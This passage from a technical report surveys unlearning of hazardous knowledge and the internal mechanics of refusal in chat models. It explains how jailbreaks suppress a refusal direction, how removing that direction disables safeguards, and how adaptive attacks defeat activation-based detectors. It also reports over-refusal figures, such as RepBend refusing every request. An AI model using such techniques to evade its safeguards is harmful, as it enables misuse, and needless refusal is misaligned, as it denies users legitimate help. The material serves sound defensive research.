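Xiao and colleagues therefore built a method that unlearns along the minor components. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, RMU reduced the model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but relearning brought it back to 54.6%. Adding the new method to RMU made almost no difference, and accuracy still returned to 53.9%. The method helped much more when combined with an existing technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The best combination scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after relearning, and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than half a point. These results support the idea that the direction of a change affects how long it lasts, but the new method's weak result without that technique suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

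Principal components are statistical summaries, and using them this way doesn't require knowing what any of them means. But the best combination acted on the outputs of MLP layers because earlier research on mechanisms had found that facts are stored there. The same two additions to RMU, which disrupts the residual stream instead, left the model at 43.3% after relearning.

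## Training models so that hazardous knowledge can be cut out

The editing and unlearning methods described so far start from a finished model, in which training has put each fact wherever it happened to be useful. A developer who controls the training can instead decide in advance which part of the network will hold certain knowledge, then delete that part afterwards without having to search for the knowledge.

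### A benchmark for hazardous knowledge, and the standard way to unlearn it

A developer who wants to delete a model's weapons knowledge has to measure it, but publishing questions about that knowledge could help people who would misuse it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gets around this problem with questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, which don't contain the hazardous information itself. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version published at the ICML conference later that year had 3,668.

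Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models were about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

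Li and colleagues also built RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which became the standard baseline for unlearning. In the first version, which had another name, the researchers ran two prompts for a keyword such as "bioterrorism", one telling the model that it was a novice at the subject and the other that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activation from the novice one to get a direction from expert toward novice, then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in that direction.

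RMU itself uses a random direction instead. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out its objective, which in simplified notation is

loss = ‖h_new(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(ordinary text) − h_old(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the activation at one chosen layer, before or after the change, u is a random direction of length one, c scales u to give the target for hazardous text, and α sets how heavily to penalize changes to the activations on ordinary text. Suppose hazardous text produces the activation (2, 1, 3), u is (0.6, 0, −0.8) and c is 10. The target is then (6, 0, −8), and the first term starts at 16 + 1 + 121 = 138. Training reduces this term by changing the weights of a few layers. Later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless vector for every hazardous passage. To do this, a developer needs a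 collection of virology papers but doesn't need to know how the model represents virology.

The original version worked well on the tests used at the time. It reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes did little better than chance at recovering the answers. Before unlearning, an automated search for jailbreaks got answers out of a larger model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, 2,500 steps of the search produced only gibberish, although Li and colleagues tried this on just one question from each of two subjects. The method was also imprecise, and removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

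None of these tests retrained the model, and Deeb and Roger later used retraining to bring back most of what RMU had hidden. RMU can also fail before any retraining. Atil and colleagues found that it barely changed the combined score for forgetting and retention in three of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, on which RMU had done well in the PISCES experiments, so its success probably depends a good deal on tuning.

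### Leaving the data out

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey three families of unlearning methods and judge them by whether the unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. No method they reviewed meets this strict standard. The obvious way to meet it is to leave the data out of training from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models' training data included text related to biological threats, while others' had it filtered out. To build the filters, they used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology collection. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.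 In a later phase, they used a more careful filter that passed such documents to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the main models.

The filtered models scored low on the biology questions and showed no loss in other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering requires no access to activations and no theory of how a transformer stores facts, so it is the baseline for judging any method that works on the model's internal structure.

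It has three weaknesses. The first is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if that fact appears in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues got some protection against this by adding circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that disrupts activations on harmful text, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

Filtering also depends on imperfect labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would discard less of the useful biology but let more dangerous material through. Finally, each filtered dataset produces one model, so a company that wants to give a vetted virology laboratory a model trained on virology, and everyone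 else a model trained without it, has to pay for two training runs.

### Reserving part of the network

Shilov and colleagues were mainly concerned with the labels. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), builds on a 2024 technique called gradient routing. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates how a small change in the weight would affect the prediction error, and then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments to control which parts of the network learn from which data.

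SGTM begins by reserving a small part of every layer for the target subject. In the main experiment, which targeted biology, the reserved part was one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096. What happens next depends on the text:

- On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but the training procedure sets the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from it.
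- On text that is confidently about something else, the procedure sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to do without them.
- On all remaining text, training proceeds as usual and every weight can change.

Suppose an unreserved weight is 0.50 with a gradient of 0.4, a reserved weight is 0.20 with a gradient of −0.3, and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary update would change them to 0.46 and 0.23. The mask for biology text blocks the first change, so the weights become 0.50 and 0.23. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets all the reserved weights to zero.

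Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. A model this small can't answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so they measured how badly each model predicted the text of held-out biology articles.

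For any given level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. By the end of training, it did better on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, and worse on biology than the weakly filtered one. It had learned something from articles in neighbouring subjects without picking up as much of the biology in them. SGTM also slowed the learning of everything else, which amounted to a compute penalty of 5–6%. Filtering sped up the learning of other subjects, because they received the compute that would have gone to biology.

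The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the model unlearned with RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million for the SGTM model. By the percentages above, the original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took about two thirds of that amount after SGTM and less than a tenth after RMU.

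But the strictly filtered model also needed 92 million tokens. SGTM was therefore no more durable than strict filtering, which leaves the training procedure unchanged and requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Some of SGTM's durability may also come from slight undertraining. Shilov and colleagues compared it with an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, chosen to match SGTM's general performance, and the two relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages. SGTM did offer a better tradeoff between durability and collateral loss, because the strict filter achieved its durability by also removing medicine and chemistry.

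### Why mislabelled text ends up in the reserved part

An article labeled as history, such as one on a nineteenth-century explorer, may contain a good deal of biology. If a filter misses that biology, the whole network can learn from it. SGTM appears to divert most of this material into the reserved weights even when the label doesn't identify it.

To measure the effect, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They compared each model, after deletion, with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish:

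leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do as well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, a model with 64 million parameters saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved part was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. The method's leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by commercial standards.

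The usual explanation is absorption. Training on the labelled Spanish has already made the reserved neurons respond to Spanish, so they are also active on unlabelled Spanish stories. The gradient of a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a reserved neuron has an activation of 3 and an unreserved one 0.5, the same error signal changes the reserved neuron's output weights six times as much. As the reserved neurons get better at Spanish, they respond more strongly to the next Spanish story and learn still more from it, so the labels are needed only to start the process.

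Measurements of the gradients support part of this account. With all masking switched off, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did. But the unreserved weights got updates of similar size from both languages, which makes it hard to explain why they learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they can only partly explain why the method tolerates bad labels.

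### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The team, mostly from AE Studio and working with Anthropic, called the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM adds a small MLP module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the general weights only some of the time. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the general weights learn to work with or without it.

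The main test used a model with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues scored the models by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

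Deleting modules gave almost the same ratios as training separate models on filtered data, for the general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. GRAM needed only one training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five versions. GRAM's four modules could also be kept or deleted in any combination, which gives sixteen versions of the model. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a subject widened with size, although Roland and colleagues could do only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

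GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, the compute ratio on deleted subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. This large difference suggests that absorption also occurs outside children's stories in Spanish, but Roland and colleagues leave open whether absorption explains the result.

When labels were complete, though, a simpler method did as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This requires no changes inside the original training run. The adapters did worse than GRAM when several were switched on together or when labels were missing, and Roland and colleagues warn that the small amount of specialised text favoured the adapters. The attack in these experiments was also mild. It involved fine-tuning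 on about half a million tokens for each removed subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company does not use GRAM in any production model and may never do so. No other leading developer is known to use a method of this kind. Roland and colleagues admit that the method would take considerable engineering, and they haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Leading developers have adopted filtering instead. Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as examples.

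Another difficulty with both filtering and GRAM is that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself, or pick it up from documents in its prompt. On the forum LessWrong, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge would still be worthwhile, because an attacker would have to feed the model a great deal of virology, which costs money and which the company running the model could notice. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can run the model themselves and the company can't notice what they feed it.

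### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place when training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method for models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model in the paper's headline result, has 256 experts, or MLP blocks, in each of its 40 layers, and its router picks eight of them for each token.

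REX adds eight more experts to every layer. Jin and colleagues counted how often the router chose each existing expert for hazardous text and for general text, then ranked the experts by the difference. An expert that handles 12% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones is more specialized than one that handles 40% and 38%, so it ranks higher. REX copies the eight highest-ranked experts to make the new ones and scales down the originals, by half in the Qwen biology run.

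Training then continues on both kinds of text under a rule like SGTM's. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, while general text can update only the old ones and is processed with the new ones switched off. Extra terms in the objective push the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. The Qwen biology run differed because its settings held the new experts fixed. Relocation in that run consisted of copying specialists, weakening the originals, and retraining the old experts and the router. Before release, the developer deletes the new experts.

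The table shows how each step affected Qwen's accuracy, in percent. The last three rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed life sciences material.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
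| The cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| RMU alone, tuned as a competing method | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| *After fine-tuning:* REX, new experts deleted at the end | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| *After fine-tuning:* REX, new experts deleted beforehand | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| *After fine-tuning:* RMU alone | 78.3 | 82.0 |

Removing the new experts from the cleaned model lowers its score by 48.4 points on WMDP-Bio and 2.9 points on MMLU. This is good evidence that those experts can supply the hazardous knowledge. In another of the models, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. However, REX's deeper removal came with more collateral loss than RMU alone. The released model scores 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen, with most of the loss in biology and health, whereas RMU alone did not lower the score.

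As the second row shows, deleting the new experts without any clean-up left the model at 62.9%, far above chance. Some of the knowledge remained in the old experts, where forgetting was incomplete, and some was in components that REX never trains, such as the attention heads. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a light version of RMU on a few early layers of the remaining model, which lowered the score further, to 32.4%.

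Fine-tuning tends to undo RMU's effects, and the fine-tuned rows suggest that it did so here. With RMU alone, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, although the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences. With REX, it rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, but that result requires the developer to fine-tune the model with the new experts in place and delete them afterwards. The router then sends biology-related tokens to those experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them also removes whatever they learned. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts first and then fine-tuned, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it had been before the clean-up. In Intern-S2 the corresponding figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning reversed the clean-up but not the deletion. In the third model, Gemma 4, the clean-up partly held, and on cybersecurity it held better in all three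 models.

The order matters a great deal for safety because anyone who downloads the public model can only fine-tune it after the deletion. The relevant number for that person is 63.0%, and someone who wanted the knowledge back would fine-tune on virology papers instead of ordinary instructions. REX works well for a narrower problem, letting a company keep improving a model before release without bringing back the knowledge it meant to remove.

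### Found structure and imposed structure

These methods come close to understanding a model, by the definition in Barez and colleagues' survey. A developer who deletes a virology module and sees the model lose its knowledge of virology has intervened on an internal part and established what it does. The developer also knew in advance what the module was for, whereas nobody knows this about an ordinary neuron. But the module's inner workings are as opaque as the rest of the network. The experiments don't show how it gets from the name of a virus to a fact about that virus, and developers don't need to know this to remove the module.

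These methods also used surprisingly few findings from interpretability. GRAM puts its modules in the MLP layers, where much factual recall seems to happen, but Roland and colleagues report that other arrangements with the same number of parameters can work equally well. RMU became the standard after its inventors replaced a meaningful direction with a random one. REX relies most on structure already in the model, since it starts from experts that had partly specialized during training. It finds them by counting how often the router uses them, which is much cruder than tracing a circuit. Filtering, which doesn't use the model's structure at all, still works about as well as any of these methods when the labels are good.

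Imposed structure has a clear advantage when training data is badly labeled, and it lets developers get several versions of a model from one training run. Neither benefit depends on being able to read the network. The main limitation is that someone has to name the danger before training and collect examples of it. If a model turns out to have an ability that nobody planned for, there is no module to delete, and developers have to search the finished network. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including this one, can separate them cleanly.

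## How chat models refuse, and why jailbreaks work

If dangerous knowledge stays in a model, the usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse requests for it. Refusal training is much easier than removing the knowledge, but it leaves the model able to answer, so a jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal. Jailbreaks still work on some of the best-defended models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Two families of automated attack succeeded between 2.7% and 8.2% of the time, depending on the model, and the newest model was the least robust.

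### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) has shaped current thinking about refusal more than any other research. According to an earlier post on the project, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers first looked for a refusal circuit, using activation patching to find the attention heads and neurons that contribute most. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they turned to the residual stream.

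The researchers took a difference of means there, as in the earlier Texas example. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations must come from the request. For each layer and token position, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

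If this direction controls refusal, adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. Both predictions held in all 13 open chat models tested, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and refusals fell sharply when the direction was removed. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

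Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU afterwards, compared with 79.9% before. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

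Results varied more on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Without the direction, Qwen 7B complied with 79% of them. Llama 2 7B complied with 80%, but with only 23% when its default safety instructions came before the request, so it seems to have had some way of refusing that didn't depend on the direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reported that removing the direction made twelve models twice as vulnerable to plainly worded harmful requests.

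Anyone who has a model's weights can use the finding to switch off refusal. Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, later counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has done this.

### What an adversarial suffix does

Some jailbreaks append a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, to a harmful request. Automated searches can find such strings but don't explain why they work. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length instead. The refusal direction was strong in the unchanged requests and in those with random text, but with the suffix it dropped to about the level of a harmless request.

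They then examined the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request, where the harmful content is. When the suffix was present, they attended to it instead and added much less to the refusal direction. This explanation is satisfying, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

Later work gives it some support. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the refusal direction under six jailbreaks, some of which rewrite or reframe the request in ordinary language. All six weakened the refusal direction, by as much as 83%.

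### More than one direction

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more by optimising directions for their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative:

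r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

For example, the cone with basis directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone got weaker as its dimension rose.

Removing one direction works so well, even though several control refusal, partly because the directions depend on one another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. On its own, each was less effective than the original, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or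 more together prevented refusal more often than removing the original one.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is missing information or they can't do a task. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Removing a single direction usually left most of the test refusals in place, although in Qwen-7B, removing either of two directions eliminated more than half. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together eliminated between 70% and 87%, depending on the model.

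Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more, and only the style of refusal differed between them, from moral disapproval to a short statement that it did not understand. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, along with many specialised ones. Adding a refusal direction is a poor defence, because Gemma refused every prompt in the test, both harmful and harmless, when the main safety direction was turned up.

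Refusal may be so easy to remove because the refusals in training examples nearly always start the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with about a billion parameters and found that repetitive openings concentrated the changes from training in a few dimensions. Training on more varied openings spread these changes out and made refusal harder to remove.

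### Harmfulness without refusal

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the earlier position, but by whether the model refused at the later one, where harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of harmless requests.

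*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then tested whether the harmfulness direction had a causal role of its own. The researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. In the discussion under a forum post about the research, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply make words of refusal more likely. If so, it could be pushing the model toward "No", and the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model still represented the request as harmless.

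A jailbreak may suppress refusal without removing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal stayed strong for some jailbroken prompts, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on it. Even when refusal fails, a defence could use the signal to flag the request, as the next section discusses, or train the model to act on it.

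How much of the harmfulness signal survives depends on the jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack. Prompts that asked the model to play a character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that an attacking model had reworded to sound innocent suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both signals and looked much like harmless prompts on these measures.

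The harm often became visible again once the model started to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the role-playing and reworded attacks looked like any other harmful text, but the model had already begun to comply, so the signal came too late to stop it. The code attacks produced only a moderate signal even then.

The model complied with the reworded prompts even though its refusal direction was active. Coalson and Hong tested the same rewording method and found that it weakened the refusal direction. The two findings may be compatible, because Coalson and Hong averaged over layers, while the comparison by Chua and colleagues comes from one late layer. Still, a weak refusal signal cannot fully explain every jailbreak.

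### Thirty-five components to suppress one word

None of these studies explains how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show how difficult this could be to explain by studying a much simpler conflict. They told Llama 2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade them to say the correct answer. For example, a model might have to name the state where the Golden Gate Bridge is without saying "California". The models often gave a wrong answer.

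Wang and colleagues split the model into more than 1,000 components and ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the forbidden word. About 35 of them were needed to reproduce the full effect. They did not all work in the same way, and many relied on unreliable rules of thumb. The researchers were able to exploit a flaw in one of these rules with a prompt they wrote by hand.

Llama 2 is also one of the models in which Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction. The two results don't conflict, because every component writes to the same residual stream, and one direction can carry the combined output of dozens of heads and MLPs that each behave differently. Refusal looked complicated only when researchers looked for the components that produced this total. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers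 turn it into a refusal.

### Circuit breakers

A defence might not need to explain refusal if it can act on the states that produce harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that those states no longer lead anywhere useful. In simplified notation, the training objective is

loss = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on ordinary text

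Here h_old is the original model's activation at a chosen layer and h_new is the activation after training. The first term pushes the new activation on harmful text toward a right angle with the old one, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, a falls and b rises.

Suppose harmful text originally gave the activation (2, 1, 3). A new activation of (2, 1, 0) would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the original, so training would keep reducing the similarity. At (1, 1, −1) the similarity is zero, and the first term of the loss can't fall any further. Zou and colleagues started from the random target that RMU uses, but a version of that objective failed to train properly here.

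This approach spares developers from having to anticipate every jailbreak. They need examples of harmful replies, which look much the same inside the model whatever prompt produced them. Zou and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests both as written and under nine kinds of attack. On average, Mistral-7B complied 76.7% of the time before this training and 9.8% afterwards. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on general abilities fell by less than 1%, but Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

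One of the attacks manipulates refusal directions inside the model. It succeeded 91.2% of the time against the original Llama and 8.7% of the time against the version with circuit breakers. This fits the idea that circuit breakers protect the model by disrupting harmful text rather than by keeping refusal intact. Changing the activations may not have been necessary, since a small probe that halted harmful replies did nearly as well in a more limited test.

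Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that stronger attacks, which need access to the model's internals, succeeded against circuit-breaker models 100% of the time.

*Training with Honeypots* (2026), which extends circuit breakers, warns that this kind of training may teach a model to move or disguise its harmful activations without making it much less likely to produce the harmful text. The paper therefore adds a direct limit on the probability of that text.

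### The strongest defences of 2026

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to close the gap they had found between harmfulness and refusal. For a harmful prompt, the central part of its training objective is

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations align with the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5 and a role-playing prompt scored 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. On harmless prompts, the objective penalises any positive score. HARC applies the same rule to the opening of the reply, to catch harm that becomes visible only there. Nothing in the formula links the two directions explicitly, but training brought them closer together in the chosen layers.

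Chua and colleagues tested HARC and several other methods against four jailbreaks. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. RepBend, in the table, is another method that uses training to change a model's harmful activations. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Version of the model | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
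|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

RepBend stopped nearly every attack on Qwen, but only by refusing everything. Ordinary refusal training is a more informative comparison because it used the same examples as HARC. HARC blocked more attacks and refused far fewer harmless requests than ordinary refusal training, so some of the benefit seems to come from using the two directions. General abilities hardly changed.

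HARC was weakest against requests disguised as code, as the earlier measurements suggested it would be. These requests produce little harmfulness signal for training to strengthen, and their success rate against Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Against the larger Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 69% to 24%, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. HARC also offers little protection once someone has the weights, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke it.

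Coalson and Hong reasoned that if jailbreaks work by weakening one refusal direction, a model should have others that can take over. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Each later round finds another such direction and blocks it along with the earlier ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that also removes a refusal direction, at random during training, but it protects the existing mechanism instead of building additional ones.

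After this training, six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, a reduction of 90–97% depending on the model. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless test prompts. Among the 2026 defences that build on the refusal direction and remain usable, this one has the lowest attack success rate, while HARC appears to interfere less with harmless requests. However, the two studies used different attacks, and only the HARC tests are known to have included requests disguised as code.

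Latent adversarial training, a rival approach, gets similar results with much less knowledge of how refusal works. It disturbs a model's activations during training, to simulate a jailbreak, and teaches the model to behave well anyway. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that this avoids having to generate huge numbers of jailbreak prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applied the method to just 66 statements from personality research, none of which concerned harmful requests. Attack success on HarmBench was close to zero, both for direct requests and under five jailbreak methods, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The paper proposes that this works because personality and harm avoidance share some internal structure, but the method didn't require locating that structure.

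Low attack success rates can also be misleading if the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attacks designed to defeat it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tested such attacks on JBShield, a defence that checks a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak. A standard attack never succeeded, but a version adapted to JBShield's detection rule succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. A rebuilt defence that compared the refusal direction across several layers and token positions limited the strongest adapted attack to a 7% success rate, even though the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked.

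## Detecting harmful requests from a model's activations

When a jailbreak stops a model from refusing but leaves intact its internal signal that the request is harmful, a separate detector can read that signal and block the reply or send the conversation for a closer check.

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders seemed better, because a person can inspect the features an autoencoder learns and see what the detector is responding to. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested whether this advantage was real.

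### A plain probe against SAE features

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that they had put a lot of work into SAEs but couldn't tell how well SAEs worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. So they compared SAEs with the obvious alternative on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

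They expected a plain probe to do well on prompts similar to its training examples, and were more interested in unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe uses the whole activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less prone to this, and if those features matched concepts such as danger or violence, it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

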